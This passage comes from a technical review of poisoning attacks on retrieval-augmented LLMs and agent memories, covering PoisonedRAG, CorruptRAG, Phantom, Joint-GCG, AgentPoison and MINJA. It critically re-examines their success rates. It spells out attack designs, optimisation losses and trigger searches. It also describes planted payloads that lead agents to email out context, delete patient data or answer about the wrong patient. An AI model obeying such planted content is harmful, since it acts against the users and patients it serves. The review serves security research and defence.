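In the main experiment, planted texts can make up all five of the texts the model reads, so they mostly avoid competition from genuine ones. Zou and colleagues measured how much this matters by varying the number of planted texts among the five. On Natural Questions, a single planted text with a copied question succeeded 48% of the time, two succeeded 76%, three 84%, four 90% and five 100%. A single text succeeded 54% of the time on HotpotQA and 44% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG's headline result therefore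 depends heavily on the number of planted texts.

Other researchers found similar success rates for a single text. Zhang and colleagues planted one PoisonedRAG text per question on Natural Questions and got success rates between 52% and 69% on four OpenAI models. Chang and colleagues got 58% with a copy of the question and one false statement.

Five texts may be realistic on the open web, where one person can put up several pages, but five similar messages in a mailbox would be easier to spot. The attacker may not need all five, though. Zhang and colleagues took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had GPT-4o mini count how many of the top five genuine texts implied the right answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. They claim that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. That claim is too strong, because their own tests with one planted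 text succeeded more often than not, but the planted texts' share of the context clearly matters.

### One text that discredits the rest

Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptRAG for an attacker who can plant only one text per question (N = 1). It has the same objective as PoisonedRAG and also uses a copy of the question as the retrieval part. The attacker has no access to the retriever or the model but must know both the correct answer and the false one.

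PoisonedRAG's payload asserts the false answer and mostly leaves out the true one, whereas CorruptRAG's payload names the true answer, describes it as outdated, and claims that the latest data confirm the false one. The other four texts in the context probably support the true answer, so the planted text gives the model a reason to discount them. Zhang and colleagues say this exploits a tendency of language models to trust recent information.

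In a second version, a language model rewrites these claims as a coherent passage, and the attacker checks the result in the same way as in PoisonedRAG. The rewritten passage is meant to change the answers to related questions too. For example, the basic version can make a system give the wrong answer when a user asks for the century, but the system may still answer correctly when asked whether it is the 19th.

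The table gives success rates on Natural Questions with one planted text per question.

| Planted text | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG's false passage | 54% | 69% | 52% | 58% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 76% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| CorruptRAG, basic version | 90% | 97% | 89% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 94% | 95% | 85% | 93% |

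All four texts contained the question. PoisonedRAG's passage reached the top five for 99% of the questions and CorruptRAG's for 98%, so CorruptRAG's gain came entirely from its payload. On GPT-4o mini, its conditional success rate was 99%, up from about 70% for PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG also did about equally well when the retriever returned 30 texts instead of five, so adding genuine texts didn't weaken the attack. But all four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be less likely to accept an unsupported claim that a text is up to date.

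The order of the parts mattered more in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in PoisonedRAG. When they moved the question to the end, the basic version's success rate fell from 97% to 78%. The same change lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by only one percentage point, though with five planted texts.

### Believing a statement and obeying an instruction

An explicit instruction did worse than a false passage in Zou and colleagues' tests with five texts (62% against 97% on Natural Questions), but better in Zhang and colleagues' tests with one text. Retrieval explains part of the difference, because the instructions filled only 73% of the places in the five-text test. The two groups also used different models. But the reversal makes sense, because a false statement becomes more credible when several sources repeat it, whereas an instruction doesn't need that support if the model follows it.

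CorruptRAG's payload influences how the model treats the other texts, as an instruction would, but it doesn't order the model to do anything. Zhang and colleagues tested the difference by telling GPT-4 Turbo to disregard instructions in the retrieved material. This lowered the explicit instruction's success rate from 78% to 63% and left CorruptRAG's almost unchanged.

An attacker who wants an agent to take a particular action, such as sending a message, usually needs the model to follow a command. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues built planted texts for this purpose in *Phantom* (2024). Each text has a retrieval part and a payload part. The payload part contains the command and a string that makes the model more likely to follow it.

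Phantom's text should reach the top-k only when the user's query contains a trigger, such as the name of a brand or a celebrity. The attacker takes n ordinary queries q₁ to qₙ, makes a copy of each with the trigger t added, and looks for the retrieval part that makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = (1/n) × Σⱼ [ sim(E(p), E(qⱼ)) − sim(E(p), E(qⱼ ∥ t)) ]

Here p is the planted text without its compliance string. The attacker lowers L by making p less similar to ordinary queries and more similar to queries with the trigger. Texts that only repeated the trigger never reached the top results, so Chaudhari and colleagues used HotFlip to find a better retrieval part.

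They then optimised the compliance string on the target model, using a method that extends GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 technique for making chatbots break their rules. Like HotFlip, GCG uses gradients to choose token swaps, but its swaps make the model more likely to begin its reply with words the attacker has chosen, and a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

Chaudhari and colleagues planted a single text and tested it on 25 queries per trigger, using open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For most triggers, the retriever returned the text for more than 90% of queries. When the text told the models to give a hostile opinion of the trigger, they obeyed for 80% to 96% of queries, and they never gave such opinions without the attack. When it told them to refuse to answer, they refused 67% to 100% of the time. But some of these models often refused even without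 the attack. For questions that mentioned Spotify, Gemma-7B refused 57% of the time without the attack and 67% with it.

Many of these attacks worked without the compliance string. Given the command alone, all four models refused as instructed, and two also gave the hostile opinion. On the other two models, the string raised the success rate for hostile opinions by about 38 percentage points. It made the largest difference when the command conflicted directly with the model's safety training. Vicuna-7B never insulted the user in response to the command alone, but did so for 52% of queries once the researchers added the string.

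In the most relevant test for agents, Llama 3 8B had access to an email tool. The planted command was to email the text in the model's context to an outside address. The model used the tool correctly for 64.0% of queries, although no user had asked it to send anything. The command alone worked for 54.7%, so the optimised string added only about nine points. The experiment used one trigger and one small model from 2024, so the 64% is weak evidence of how often a current agent would obey. But the experiment does show that one retrieved text can cause an action as well as a false answer.

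Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, an application that searches files on the user's own computer. They didn't know which retriever it used, so they optimised the retrieval part on Contriever, and they used the commands without a compliance string. The application produced a hostile opinion in one example and revealed the retrieved emails in another. They give no success rate for these demonstrations.

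### Putting the instruction in the query

*PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the command in the user's query rather than in the planted text, as Phantom does. The attacker controls something between the user and the system, such as a compromised browser plug-in or a proxy server, and uses it to add the same ending to every query. The ending is an instruction to answer a different question, which the attacker has chosen. As in PoisonedRAG, the planted passages start with that question and support a false answer to it.

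The added ending affects both steps. It contains the attacker's question, so it moves the query's embedding towards the planted passages, and it also directs the model to answer that question. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know what users will ask. For a query q drawn from all possible queries, an added ending δ and a set P of planted passages, the attacker maximises the probability that the false answer appears in:

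LLM(q ∥ δ, top-k(q ∥ δ, D ∪ P))

The average success rate was 98.1%, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG. The comparison isn't fair, because PoisonedRAG's attacker can't change the query, and someone who can rewrite every query already has considerable control over the system. The added ending alone, which is a more useful comparison, succeeded 45.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that a model often ignores the instruction when nothing in the retrieved texts supports it. The false statements in the planted passages provide that support.

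This differs from indirect prompt injection because the instruction reaches the model through the user's query rather than through retrieved content. A system that strictly separated retrieved text from the user's request would still treat the attacker's instruction as the user's.

### Does it help to optimise both parts together?

PoisonedRAG completes the payload part before searching for a retrieval part. Phantom finds the retrieval part first and then inserts the compliance string, which can lower the text's rank. In principle, an attacker could avoid such conflicts by optimising for the retriever and the model at the same time.

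In *Joint-GCG*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind PIDP-Attack, added a short sequence of tokens to PoisonedRAG texts and improved it using gradients from both the retriever and the language model. Their attacker needs the parameters of both and also sees which genuine texts the retriever returns.

Combining the two gradients is awkward because the retriever and the model have different vocabularies and split text into tokens differently. Joint-GCG handles this in three steps:

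1. It uses the tokens that both vocabularies share to train a small network that translates between them. This lets it express the retriever's gradient in terms of the model's tokens.
2. It distributes each retriever token's gradient over the token's characters, then averages over the characters of each of the model's tokens. The two gradients now refer to the same pieces of text.
3. It adds the gradients together with a weight α for the retriever and 1 − α for the model.

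The weight depends on how far the planted text's similarity score is above or below that of the best genuine text. Joint-GCG divides this difference by the average gap between neighbouring genuine texts in the ranking, which gives a number D, and sets:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

α is 0.5 when the two texts are level, 0.88 when the planted text is two average gaps ahead, and 0.12 when it is two average gaps behind. One would expect the opposite, because a text that is behind needs more help with retrieval, so the printed formula may contain a sign error.

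The researchers planted one text per question and compared Joint-GCG with two alternatives. One uses GCG to optimise the text only for the model. The other, an earlier attack called LIAR, optimises one group of tokens for the retriever and then another group for the model. The table's first two result columns cover Natural Questions with a version of Contriever, and each lists Llama 3 8B first, then Qwen2 7B. The last column averages the published success rates over all 12 combinations of three collections, two retrievers and two models.

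| How the attacker optimised the text | Reached the top five | Success rate | Average success rate, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Not reported | 50%, 34% | 44% |
| For the model only (GCG) | 72%, 72% | 72%, 70% | 86% |
| For the retriever, then the model (LIAR) | 93%, 96% | 89%, 86% | 91% |
| For both together (Joint-GCG) | 99%, 99% | 92%, 95% | 95% |

Ignoring the retriever clearly hurt the attack on Natural Questions. With the same retriever, Zou and colleagues' texts had filled 98% of the top-five places, so tokens optimised only for the model probably pushed about a quarter of the texts out of the top five. The texts that were retrieved nearly always worked. LIAR recovered most of the loss by adding separate tokens optimised for the retriever. Optimising both sets of tokens together added another 3.7 points on average, but nothing in one of the 12 combinations.

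Most of Joint-GCG's advantage over GCG comes from how it selects candidate texts rather than from the combined gradients. At each step, it generates many candidates and selects the best using a score that includes retrieval. When Wang and colleagues kept this selection rule but generated candidates using only the model's gradient, the success rate with Contriever fell by about one point on average. (They report a loss of two points, but their published figures average to one.) This version still beat GCG by more than nine points. An attacker can therefore get nearly all the benefit by checking each candidate's retrieval score, without translating between vocabularies.

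Joint-GCG also did better than Phantom at making a model refuse queries that contain a trigger. Its final success rates for three triggers were 88%, 92% and 96%, against 80%, 84% and 88% for Phantom. Each test had 25 queries, so each gap is a difference of two queries, and the researchers ran each test once.

The high success rates depend on the attacker's knowledge of the genuine texts. In one test on MS MARCO, the researchers optimised against stand-in texts written by a language model instead of the ones the retriever would return. With Contriever, the planted texts still reached the top five every time, but the success rate on Llama 3 fell from 94% to 62%, compared with 51% without any optimisation. The added tokens seem to work mainly in combination with the particular texts around them.

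Joint optimisation also depends on access to the right model. With the BGE retriever on MS MARCO, texts optimised for Llama 3 succeeded 87% of the time on Llama 3 but 41% on Qwen2, where unoptimised texts reached 27%. Optimising on the open models improved the success rate by only two points on GPT-4o, whose parameters the attacker doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues' CorruptRAG reached 84% to 89% on GPT-4o across the same three collections with one planted text and a copied question, without using gradients. The retrievers differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but for an attacker without the model's parameters, a better argument in the planted text seems to help far more than joint optimisation.

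## How does AgentPoison hide a trigger in an agent's memory?

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG shape the planted text to match the user's unaltered query, whereas AgentPoison needs the same trigger in both the planted text and the query. The attacker searches for a short trigger, writes it into a few entries in the agent's memory, and relies on it appearing in a later query. This makes AgentPoison a backdoor, an attack that stays dormant until its trigger appears. Earlier backdoor attacks on agents tampered with the model's training data, but AgentPoison changes only the memory.

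### What the attacker stores

Chen and colleagues attack memories that pair past queries with their solutions. The stored query serves as the retrieval part and the solution as the payload part. The retriever compares a new query only with the stored queries and never embeds the solutions, so a harmful solution can't lower its entry's ranking. This makes the attacker's job easier than in a document collection.

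To build an entry, the attacker inserts the trigger's words into an ordinary query and adds a solution. For a question-answering agent and a health-records agent, Chen and colleagues replaced the correct solution with one that led to their chosen action. For a driving agent, they chose past situations in which stopping was already the right decision and changed only the query. Each driving entry is sound advice on its own, so someone checking the memory for bad advice would probably miss it. But if every example containing the trigger ends in a stop, the model may treat the trigger as a signal to stop.

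### Two objectives and two constraints

Let t be the trigger, q ⊕ t a query with the trigger inserted, M the genuine memory, A(t) the planted entries and a* the attacker's target action. The attacker wants this probability to be high over the queries that users might send:

P[ LLM(q ⊕ t, top-k(q ⊕ t, M ∪ A(t))) = a* ]

The attacker also wants the agent to keep taking the correct action for queries without the trigger. As with PoisonedRAG, gradients can't be used to maximise these probabilities directly, so Chen and colleagues instead minimise four scores, called losses. They calculate each loss on a sample of n ordinary queries, q₁ to qₙ.

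The uniqueness loss rewards a trigger that moves queries away from everything genuine in the memory. The attacker sorts the embeddings of the genuine stored queries into N clusters with centres c₁ to c_N and calculates:

L_uni = −(1/(N × n)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − cᵢ‖

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and the minus sign makes a larger distance a lower loss.

The compactness loss rewards a trigger that gathers all queries in one place. With m as the average embedding of the queries that contain the trigger, it is:

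L_cpt = (1/n) × Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ t) − m‖

The target-action loss is minus the average probability that the model takes the target action after it has read the retrieved examples:

L_tar = −(1/n) × Σⱼ p(a* | qⱼ ⊕ t, top-k(qⱼ ⊕ t, M ∪ A(t)))

Finally, the coherence loss measures how unnatural the query looks with the trigger in it. A small language model estimates the probability of each of its T tokens w₁ to w_T given the ones before, and unlikely tokens raise the loss:

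L_coh = −(1/T) × Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

The attacker looks for a trigger that minimises L_uni + λ × L_cpt, where L_uni is the uniqueness loss, L_cpt is the compactness loss and λ sets the weight of compactness. The trigger must also keep two other losses below fixed limits: L_tar, for producing the target action, and L_coh, for looking natural. Reducing these two losses further does not improve the objective.

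A small example shows why the attacker needs compactness as well as uniqueness. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the genuine stored queries form two clusters, centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The attacker compares two triggers on the same two queries. Trigger A moves one query to (2, 3) and the other to (2, 5), while trigger B moves both to (2, 4).

| | Average distance from the genuine centres | Average distance from their own midpoint | Combined loss with λ = 1 |
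|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 4.50 | 1 | −3.50 |
| Trigger B | 4.47 | 0 | −4.47 |

A is slightly better on uniqueness alone, but B has the lower combined loss for any λ above about 0.02. With B, a planted entry built from the first query lies exactly where the second query lands, so no genuine entry can be closer. With A, the planted entry and the second query are 2 units apart, and a genuine stored query far from its cluster's centre could lie between them. The attacker would therefore need more planted entries to cover the area.

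A weakness of the uniqueness loss is that it averages the distance to all the centres. If three centres lie on a line at 0, 1 and 10, a query at 10 is on average 6.3 units from them, and a query at 5.5 is only 4.8. The first query therefore scores better, even though it is at the centre of a genuine cluster, where planted entries would face the most competition. The losses also use straight-line distance, whereas the retriever ranks by cosine similarity. The two measures give the same ranking only if all embeddings have the same length.

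### How the search finds a trigger

The search is a version of HotFlip with extra checks:

1. Ask a language model for a short phrase related to the agent's task, and use it as the first trigger. The attacker can start with several phrases, called beams, and improve them side by side.
2. Pick one position in the trigger at random, and use the gradient of the two objectives to shortlist replacement tokens for it.
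3. Draw a sample of these tokens that favours the ones that read naturally. Then discard any token that makes the target action less likely than in the previous round, unless it still meets the limit.
4. Calculate the actual objectives for the remaining candidates, keep the best triggers and return to step 2 until they stop improving.

The limit on the target action is soft in step 3 because hardly any candidate meets it in the early rounds. The gradient comes only from uniqueness and compactness, so the search can use the model's behaviour to reject tokens but not to propose them. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues kept a single beam, which makes the procedure a greedy search. Their published limit for L_tar seems to contain an error. It is positive, but L_tar is the negative of a probability and never exceeds zero, so every trigger would pass. They probably meant a minimum probability.

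An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes the target action. Chen and colleagues prove that this estimate comes within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − γ, if the number of samples is at least:

(64/ε²) × (2d × ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ))

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. Even with d = 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 89,000 samples, and Chen and colleagues don't calculate d for a real language model. The theorem shows that the number of samples needed doesn't grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks, but it doesn't predict how many runs an attacker would need.

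### Three agents under attack

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three existing agents.

| | Driving (Agent-Driver) | Question answering (ReAct on StrategyQA) | Health records (EHRAgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine memory | 23,000 driving situations | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 700 solved tasks |
| Planted entries | 20 (0.09%) | 4 (0.04%) | 2 (0.29%) |
| Test queries | 250 | 229 | 100 |
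| Target action | A sudden stop | Reasoning that points out the trigger | A reasoning step that calls for deleting a patient's data |
| Final effect | The planned path strays too far from the correct one | A wrong or unhelpful answer | A command that deletes data |

EHRAgent normally starts with only four stored examples. With so few, nearly every attack worked, so the researchers enlarged the memory to make the attacks easier to compare. This suggests that a new agent with an almost empty memory is an especially easy target.

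The researchers ran each agent with GPT-3.5 and with Llama 3, and with two types of retriever: one trained together with a language model ("end-to-end") and one trained separately to place matching texts close together ("contrastive"). They compared AgentPoison with four other ways of choosing a trigger. GCG optimises only for the target action. BadChain uses obscure phrases written by a language model. AutoDAN was originally developed to write readable jailbreaks, but in this comparison it optimises for both retrieval and the target action. The corpus poisoning attack, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2023, optimises for retrieval. The table averages the published figures over all 12 combinations of agent, model and retriever type.

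| How the attacker chose the trigger | Retrieval | Target action, once retrieved | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 50% | 39% |
| BadChain | 27% | 47% | 42% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 48% | 44% |
| Corpus poisoning attack | 58% | 47% | 49% |
| AgentPoison | 81% | 59% | 63% |

AgentPoison's clearest advantage is in retrieval. It also had little effect on accuracy for queries without the trigger, whereas the corpus poisoning attack lowered the driving agent's accuracy by about five percentage points and the question-answering agent's by up to 11. Chen and colleagues report an average effect of 0.74 points for AgentPoison on these queries, but that figure matches their table only if increases in accuracy are counted as zero. The individual changes range from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.3, which looks more like noise than a consistent loss.

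In their abstract, Chen and colleagues claim an average attack success rate of at least 80% on each agent, with less than 0.1% of the memory poisoned. Only the average retrieval rate matches the 80% figure, and the averages for the target action and the final effect are about 20 points lower. Even retrieval fell short on question answering, where it averaged about 64%. Their introduction gives the retrieval and final-effect rates separately, as does *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a review of attacks on agents and their defences. But the survey repeats the claim that less than 0.1% of the memory was poisoned, when the share for the health-records agent was almost three times that limit.

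### Do ordinary failures count as successes?

In eight of AgentPoison's 12 combinations, the final effect occurred more often than the retrieval rate multiplied by the target-action rate would allow. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, for example, the question-answering agent retrieved only planted entries for 66.7% of the questions and took the target action in 21.7% of those cases. That is about 14% of all questions, but Chen and colleagues report a final effect of 72.5%.

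Part of the gap may come from the strict retrieval measure, which doesn't count retrievals that mix planted and genuine examples. Chen and colleagues chose this measure because some agents filter what they retrieve. In Agent-Driver, for example, a model picks the most relevant of the retrieved situations, and it might pick a genuine one even if all the others were planted.

For question answering, however, the definition of the final effect explains much of the gap. It includes any wrong or unhelpful answer, and the agent's error rate without an attack was already between 33% and 53%, depending on the model and retriever. BadChain provides the best evidence that these errors count toward the final effect. In one combination with Llama 3, its planted entries filled the retrieval results for only 1.2% of the questions and never produced the target action, but the final effect was still 45.1%.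 The same agent without an attack was wrong 49.0% of the time.

Subtracting the ordinary error rates leaves AgentPoison with an increase of 20 to 30 points, far less than the 59% to 73% that Chen and colleagues report for this agent. Even this rough estimate may be too high, because an odd phrase in the question could confuse the agent by itself.

The measure of the attack's final effect on the driving agent probably includes ordinary failures too, because it counts any planned path that departs from the correct one by more than a set amount over the next three seconds, whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the planner does this without an attack.

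The health-records agent is different, because an ordinary mistake shouldn't produce a command to delete data. With Llama 3, the agent almost always retrieved only planted entries, but it took the target action in just 22% and 8% of those cases, depending on the retriever. Yet the final effect reached 66% and 69%. Perhaps Llama 3 copied the deletion command from the examples without first writing the reasoning step that counts as the target action. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, taking the target action more than 90% of the time while the final effect stayed below 60%.

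Comparing the attack with a clean run would settle such questions. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which attacks agents with forged records of their own reasoning, runs every task twice with the same random seeds, once with an empty memory and once after the attack. An attack counts as successful only if the first run was safe and the second produced the attacker's action. By that standard, a question the agent would have got wrong anyway wouldn't count as a success.

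### What each loss contributes

Chen and colleagues removed one loss at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever. The table gives the retrieval rates.

| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four losses | 80.0% | 65.5% | 98.9% |
| Without uniqueness | 57.4% | 25.5% | 65.6% |
| Without compactness | 63.0% | 38.6% | 82.0% |
| Without the target action | 81.3% | 57.1% | 90.2% |
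| Without coherence | 83.5% | 67.7% | 95.4% |

The uniqueness and compactness objectives both matter, but uniqueness matters more and does more to protect accuracy on ordinary queries. Removing uniqueness lowered that accuracy by 3 to 9 points, while removing compactness lowered it by at most 3. These figures, reported by Chen and colleagues, contradict their claim that accuracy depends more on compactness.

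The constraint on the target action made little difference to how the model behaved. Without it, the target-action rate fell by about 7 points on the driving agent and by less than 2 on the other two. On the health-records agent, the final effect rose from 58% to 84% when the researchers dropped the constraint. The planted examples seem to account for nearly all of the influence on the model's actions, while the trigger mainly gets those examples retrieved. The coherence constraint roughly halved how unexpected the queries were to a language model on two of the agents, which should help them get past a filter for odd text, and it reduced retrieval by at most 3.5 points.

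In further tests, one planted entry was enough for an average retrieval rate of 62%, and a one-token trigger was enough for 79%. But if a retrieval counts only when every retrieved example is planted, a single entry can succeed only in an agent that retrieves one example. Likewise, the two entries in the health-records memory could reach their near-perfect rate only if that agent retrieved no more than two examples, since an agent that retrieved five would still see at least three genuine ones.

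### Moving a trigger to another embedding model

An attacker using AgentPoison needs the parameters of an embedding model, but not necessarily the one the target uses. Chen and colleagues optimised triggers on five open models, then tested each trigger on the other models and on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, whose parameters they could not access. They report that triggers generally transferred well, and better between models with the same type of training. Their explanation is that a region far from all ordinary queries in one model's embedding space is likely to be far from them in another model trained on similar data.

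The trigger may also transfer well between embedding models for a simpler reason. Its words appear in both the planted entry and the query, and most embedding models place texts that share unusual words fairly close together. Chang and colleagues' retrieval parts don't have this advantage, because the user's query is unchanged, and they often failed on models other than the one used to produce them. The good transfer therefore depends on the attacker's influence over the query.

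### Who would put the trigger in the query?

Chen and colleagues measure success on queries that already contain the trigger. They assume the attacker has access to the memory and the embedding model but don't explain how the trigger gets into a query. Users are unlikely to type it by chance. The driving agent's trigger reads like slightly clumsy safety advice, and the other two agents' triggers are strings of words with no obvious connection to the task.

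Chang and colleagues object to experiments that put optimised tokens in the user's query. They count these among the idealised set-ups that blur the line between direct and indirect injection, because the experiments show what a planted text does after retrieval but not whether a natural query would retrieve it. Gowda (2026) also notes in *MEMSAD*, a study of how to detect poisoned memories, that AgentPoison requires access to the query channel, for instance through control of the user interface or a separate prompt injection.

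Gowda ran AgentPoison with and without the trigger. Planted entries reached the top-k results for every query with the trigger and for 25% of queries without it. Gowda treats the lower figure as a mistake in earlier reproductions, because AgentPoison is designed for queries that contain the trigger. That is fair as a test of the algorithm, but the lower figure is the relevant one for users who never type the trigger. It also suggests that planted entries surfaced for ordinary queries more often than the design intends. Gowda counts any planted entry in the results, a looser measure than Chen and colleagues use. In a test with GPT-4o mini, a tool-using agent took the target action 48% of the time after retrieving a planted entry.

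There are several ways a trigger could get into a query, and the objection is stronger against some than others.

The attacker may be one of the users. Suppose a hospital's staff share one records agent, and someone who can ask it questions wants it to delete a file. The agent might refuse an explicit request, but a query with the trigger contains no request to delete anything. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so it doesn't matter how rarely other people type it. Still, this is closer to direct injection, and the agent would need a deletion permission that the user lacks.

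An attacker could also control software between the user and the agent, as in PIDP-Attack. The attacker could then simply add an instruction to the query, although the PIDP-Attack results suggest that planted texts make the instruction much more effective.

The attacker could also persuade users to include the trigger, perhaps by publishing a prompt template containing it. A harmless-looking phrase would raise less suspicion than an instruction, and users wouldn't have to copy it exactly. When Chen and colleagues reworded the trigger in the query but left the planted entries alone, retrieval fell from 80% to 66% on the driving agent and from 99% to 85% on the health-records agent. On the question-answering agent, retrieval rose from 66% to 88%, and they don't explain the increase.

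In Chen and colleagues' driving examples, software rather than a person writes most of the query. The query lists the car's speed and the objects around it, followed by the trigger. The attacker would therefore have to get the trigger phrase into one of the software's inputs.

Outside these cases, Chang and colleagues' objection holds. If one ordinary query in 10,000 contained the trigger and the attack succeeded on 62.6% of those, it would succeed about once in every 16,000 queries. AgentPoison's results are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's query would retrieve the planted examples, though they are good evidence of what those examples can do once an agent retrieves them.

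### Later attacks change the trigger or drop it

*Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) reran AgentPoison on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, to compare it with a new attack. Other researchers have changed AgentPoison's design, often to remove one of its demanding assumptions.

AgentPoison relies on the memory storing each planted entry word for word. Many newer memory systems rewrite what they store, which could remove the trigger's words or separate them from the payload. *MemPoison* (2026) therefore optimises a trigger to survive the rewriting and stay in the same entry as the payload. The attacker plants the entry by talking to the agent and doesn't need write access to the memory, but a later query still has to contain the trigger.

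The trigger can also be in something the agent reads during a task. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* had already distinguished triggers in the user's query from triggers in the agent's intermediate observations, though for backdoors that an attacker creates during training. *MemVenom* (2026) uses triggers in observations to attack the memories of web agents, which hold images as well as text. Its planted memories ranked near the top when the agent observed the trigger and were rarely retrieved otherwise. This largely answers the objection about user queries, because anyone who can alter a web page could presumably supply the trigger. But the attacker must then plant content in both the memory and the web page, and the agent must visit that page.

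An attacker can also use the subject of the query as the trigger, instead of optimised words. Phantom's triggers were the names of brands and celebrities, and *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) likewise uses an ordinary term that victims mention for their own reasons. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), harmless prompts caused agents running on ChatGPT or DeepSeek to retrieve planted memories about 94% of the time. Across all the agents and models, about 60% of the attacks then took effect. The researchers tried only one harmless prompt per scenario and ran it once, so these rates don't show how well the attack works with different wordings.

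An attacker who gives up the optimised trigger no longer has to control the query, but can reach only users who happen to ask about something close to the attacker's goal. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) compared later queries close to that goal with queries far from it. Attacks that tried to change an agent's actions had end-to-end success rates of 3% to 66% when the query was close and 0% to 5% when it was distant. For attacks on what the model said, the ranges were 41% to 74% and 0% to 1%.

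## Can an outsider poison an agent's memory without write access?

The attacker in AgentPoison inserts entries directly into the agent's memory. Most outsiders can't do that, but the agent writes to its own memory, and much of what it saves comes from text that other people supplied. An attacker can therefore try to supply text that the agent will save.

### How an agent comes to store the attacker's text

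*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) gives a simple example. A user hands an agent a document and asks a harmless question about it. The document also contains an unrelated rule, which the agent saves in its long-term memory. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee.

Agents save outside text in several ways. Some summarise each session, so text from a web page they read can end up in the summary. Others store each completed task as a worked example. If several users share one memory, an example from one user's task can also guide the agent's work for another. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) distinguishes attackers who are legitimate users of the agent from those who never interact with it and can only leave text where the agent will read it.

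Both kinds of attacker face a longer chain than someone who plants a document in a collection. The agent must read the text, the harmful part must survive any summarising and reach the memory, a later query must retrieve it, and the model must act on it:

end-to-end success rate = P(read) × P(stored, if read) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If each of these probabilities were 80%, the attack would succeed 41% of the time. But a stored entry stays until someone removes it, so every later query gives the attack another chance to succeed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a trade-off in which agents that write and retrieve memories more freely do better on long tasks but give an attacker more openings.

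### MINJA: an attacker who can only send queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, by Dong, Xu and colleagues, presents MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker can send queries and read the replies, but can't edit the memory or change what other people ask. The attack requires all users to share one memory.

The attacker picks a victim term, such as one patient's ID number, and a target term, such as another patient's. Whenever someone makes a request about the victim, the attacker wants the agent to carry it out for the target instead. A doctor who asks for patient A's prescriptions would get patient B's.

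As in AgentPoison, the stored query is the retrieval part and the stored solution is the payload. Ideally, the query is an ordinary question about patient A. The solution is a series of reasoning steps. It starts with what Dong and colleagues call bridging steps, which falsely explain why the agent should use patient B's data to answer a question about A, and then gives the steps for looking up B.

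The attacker can't write this reasoning directly, so the agent has to produce it:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary question about A and adds an "indication prompt", a short series of statements that lead to the false explanation. The agent reasons its way to B's data and stores the exchange.
2. The attacker sends the question again without the last of the added statements. The agent can now retrieve its earlier record and copy the reasoning from it.
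3. The attacker keeps removing statements until only the ordinary question is left. By then, the agent's own records supply the explanation that the added statements used to give.

The final record's query is ordinary. When a doctor asks about A, the agent is likely to find this record and imitate it. Dong and colleagues design the records to be retrieved, without calculating similarity scores or searching for tokens. They keep the final queries ordinary and plant records from many different questions about the same victim term. This may be why the attack worked about equally well with six embedding models.

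They tested three agents: RAP, which shops on a simulated website; EHRAgent, the health-records agent that Chen and colleagues also attacked; and a question-answering agent of their own. Each row of the table covers nine pairs of victim and target terms. For each pair, they mixed 15 attack questions with other users' queries, then asked 30 new questions about the victim term. For the question-answering agent, both numbers were 10. The injection rate is the share of attack questions for which the agent produced the attacker's reasoning, and the attack rate is the same measure for the later questions about the victim term.

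| Agent and data | Model | Injection rate | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, patient IDs (MIMIC-III) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, medicines (eICU) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, products (Webshop) | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, products (Webshop) | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering (MMLU) | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering (MMLU) | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

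Success rates average 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for the attack. The attack rate is measured end to end on questions about the victim term. The shopping agent stores only tasks that the user judges successful, but that is a weak check when the user is the attacker.

The planted records had little average effect on other tasks for the shopping and hospital agents, but they lowered the question-answering agent's accuracy by 10 percentage points. That agent retrieves five examples, and on average only about 3.2 of them were genuine, so it was also retrieving planted records for questions unrelated to the victim term.

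### When genuine memories compete

These memories started nearly empty, with four records in EHRAgent and none in the other two agents. Other users then added 50 ordinary queries (30 for question answering). In the patient-ID tests, the attacker submitted each attack question with the full indication prompt and then in four shorter versions. EHRAgent stores everything, so up to 75 planted records could have competed with 54 genuine ones.

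Dong and colleagues therefore varied the number of ordinary queries, using three pairs of terms per dataset. The table gives the attack rates.

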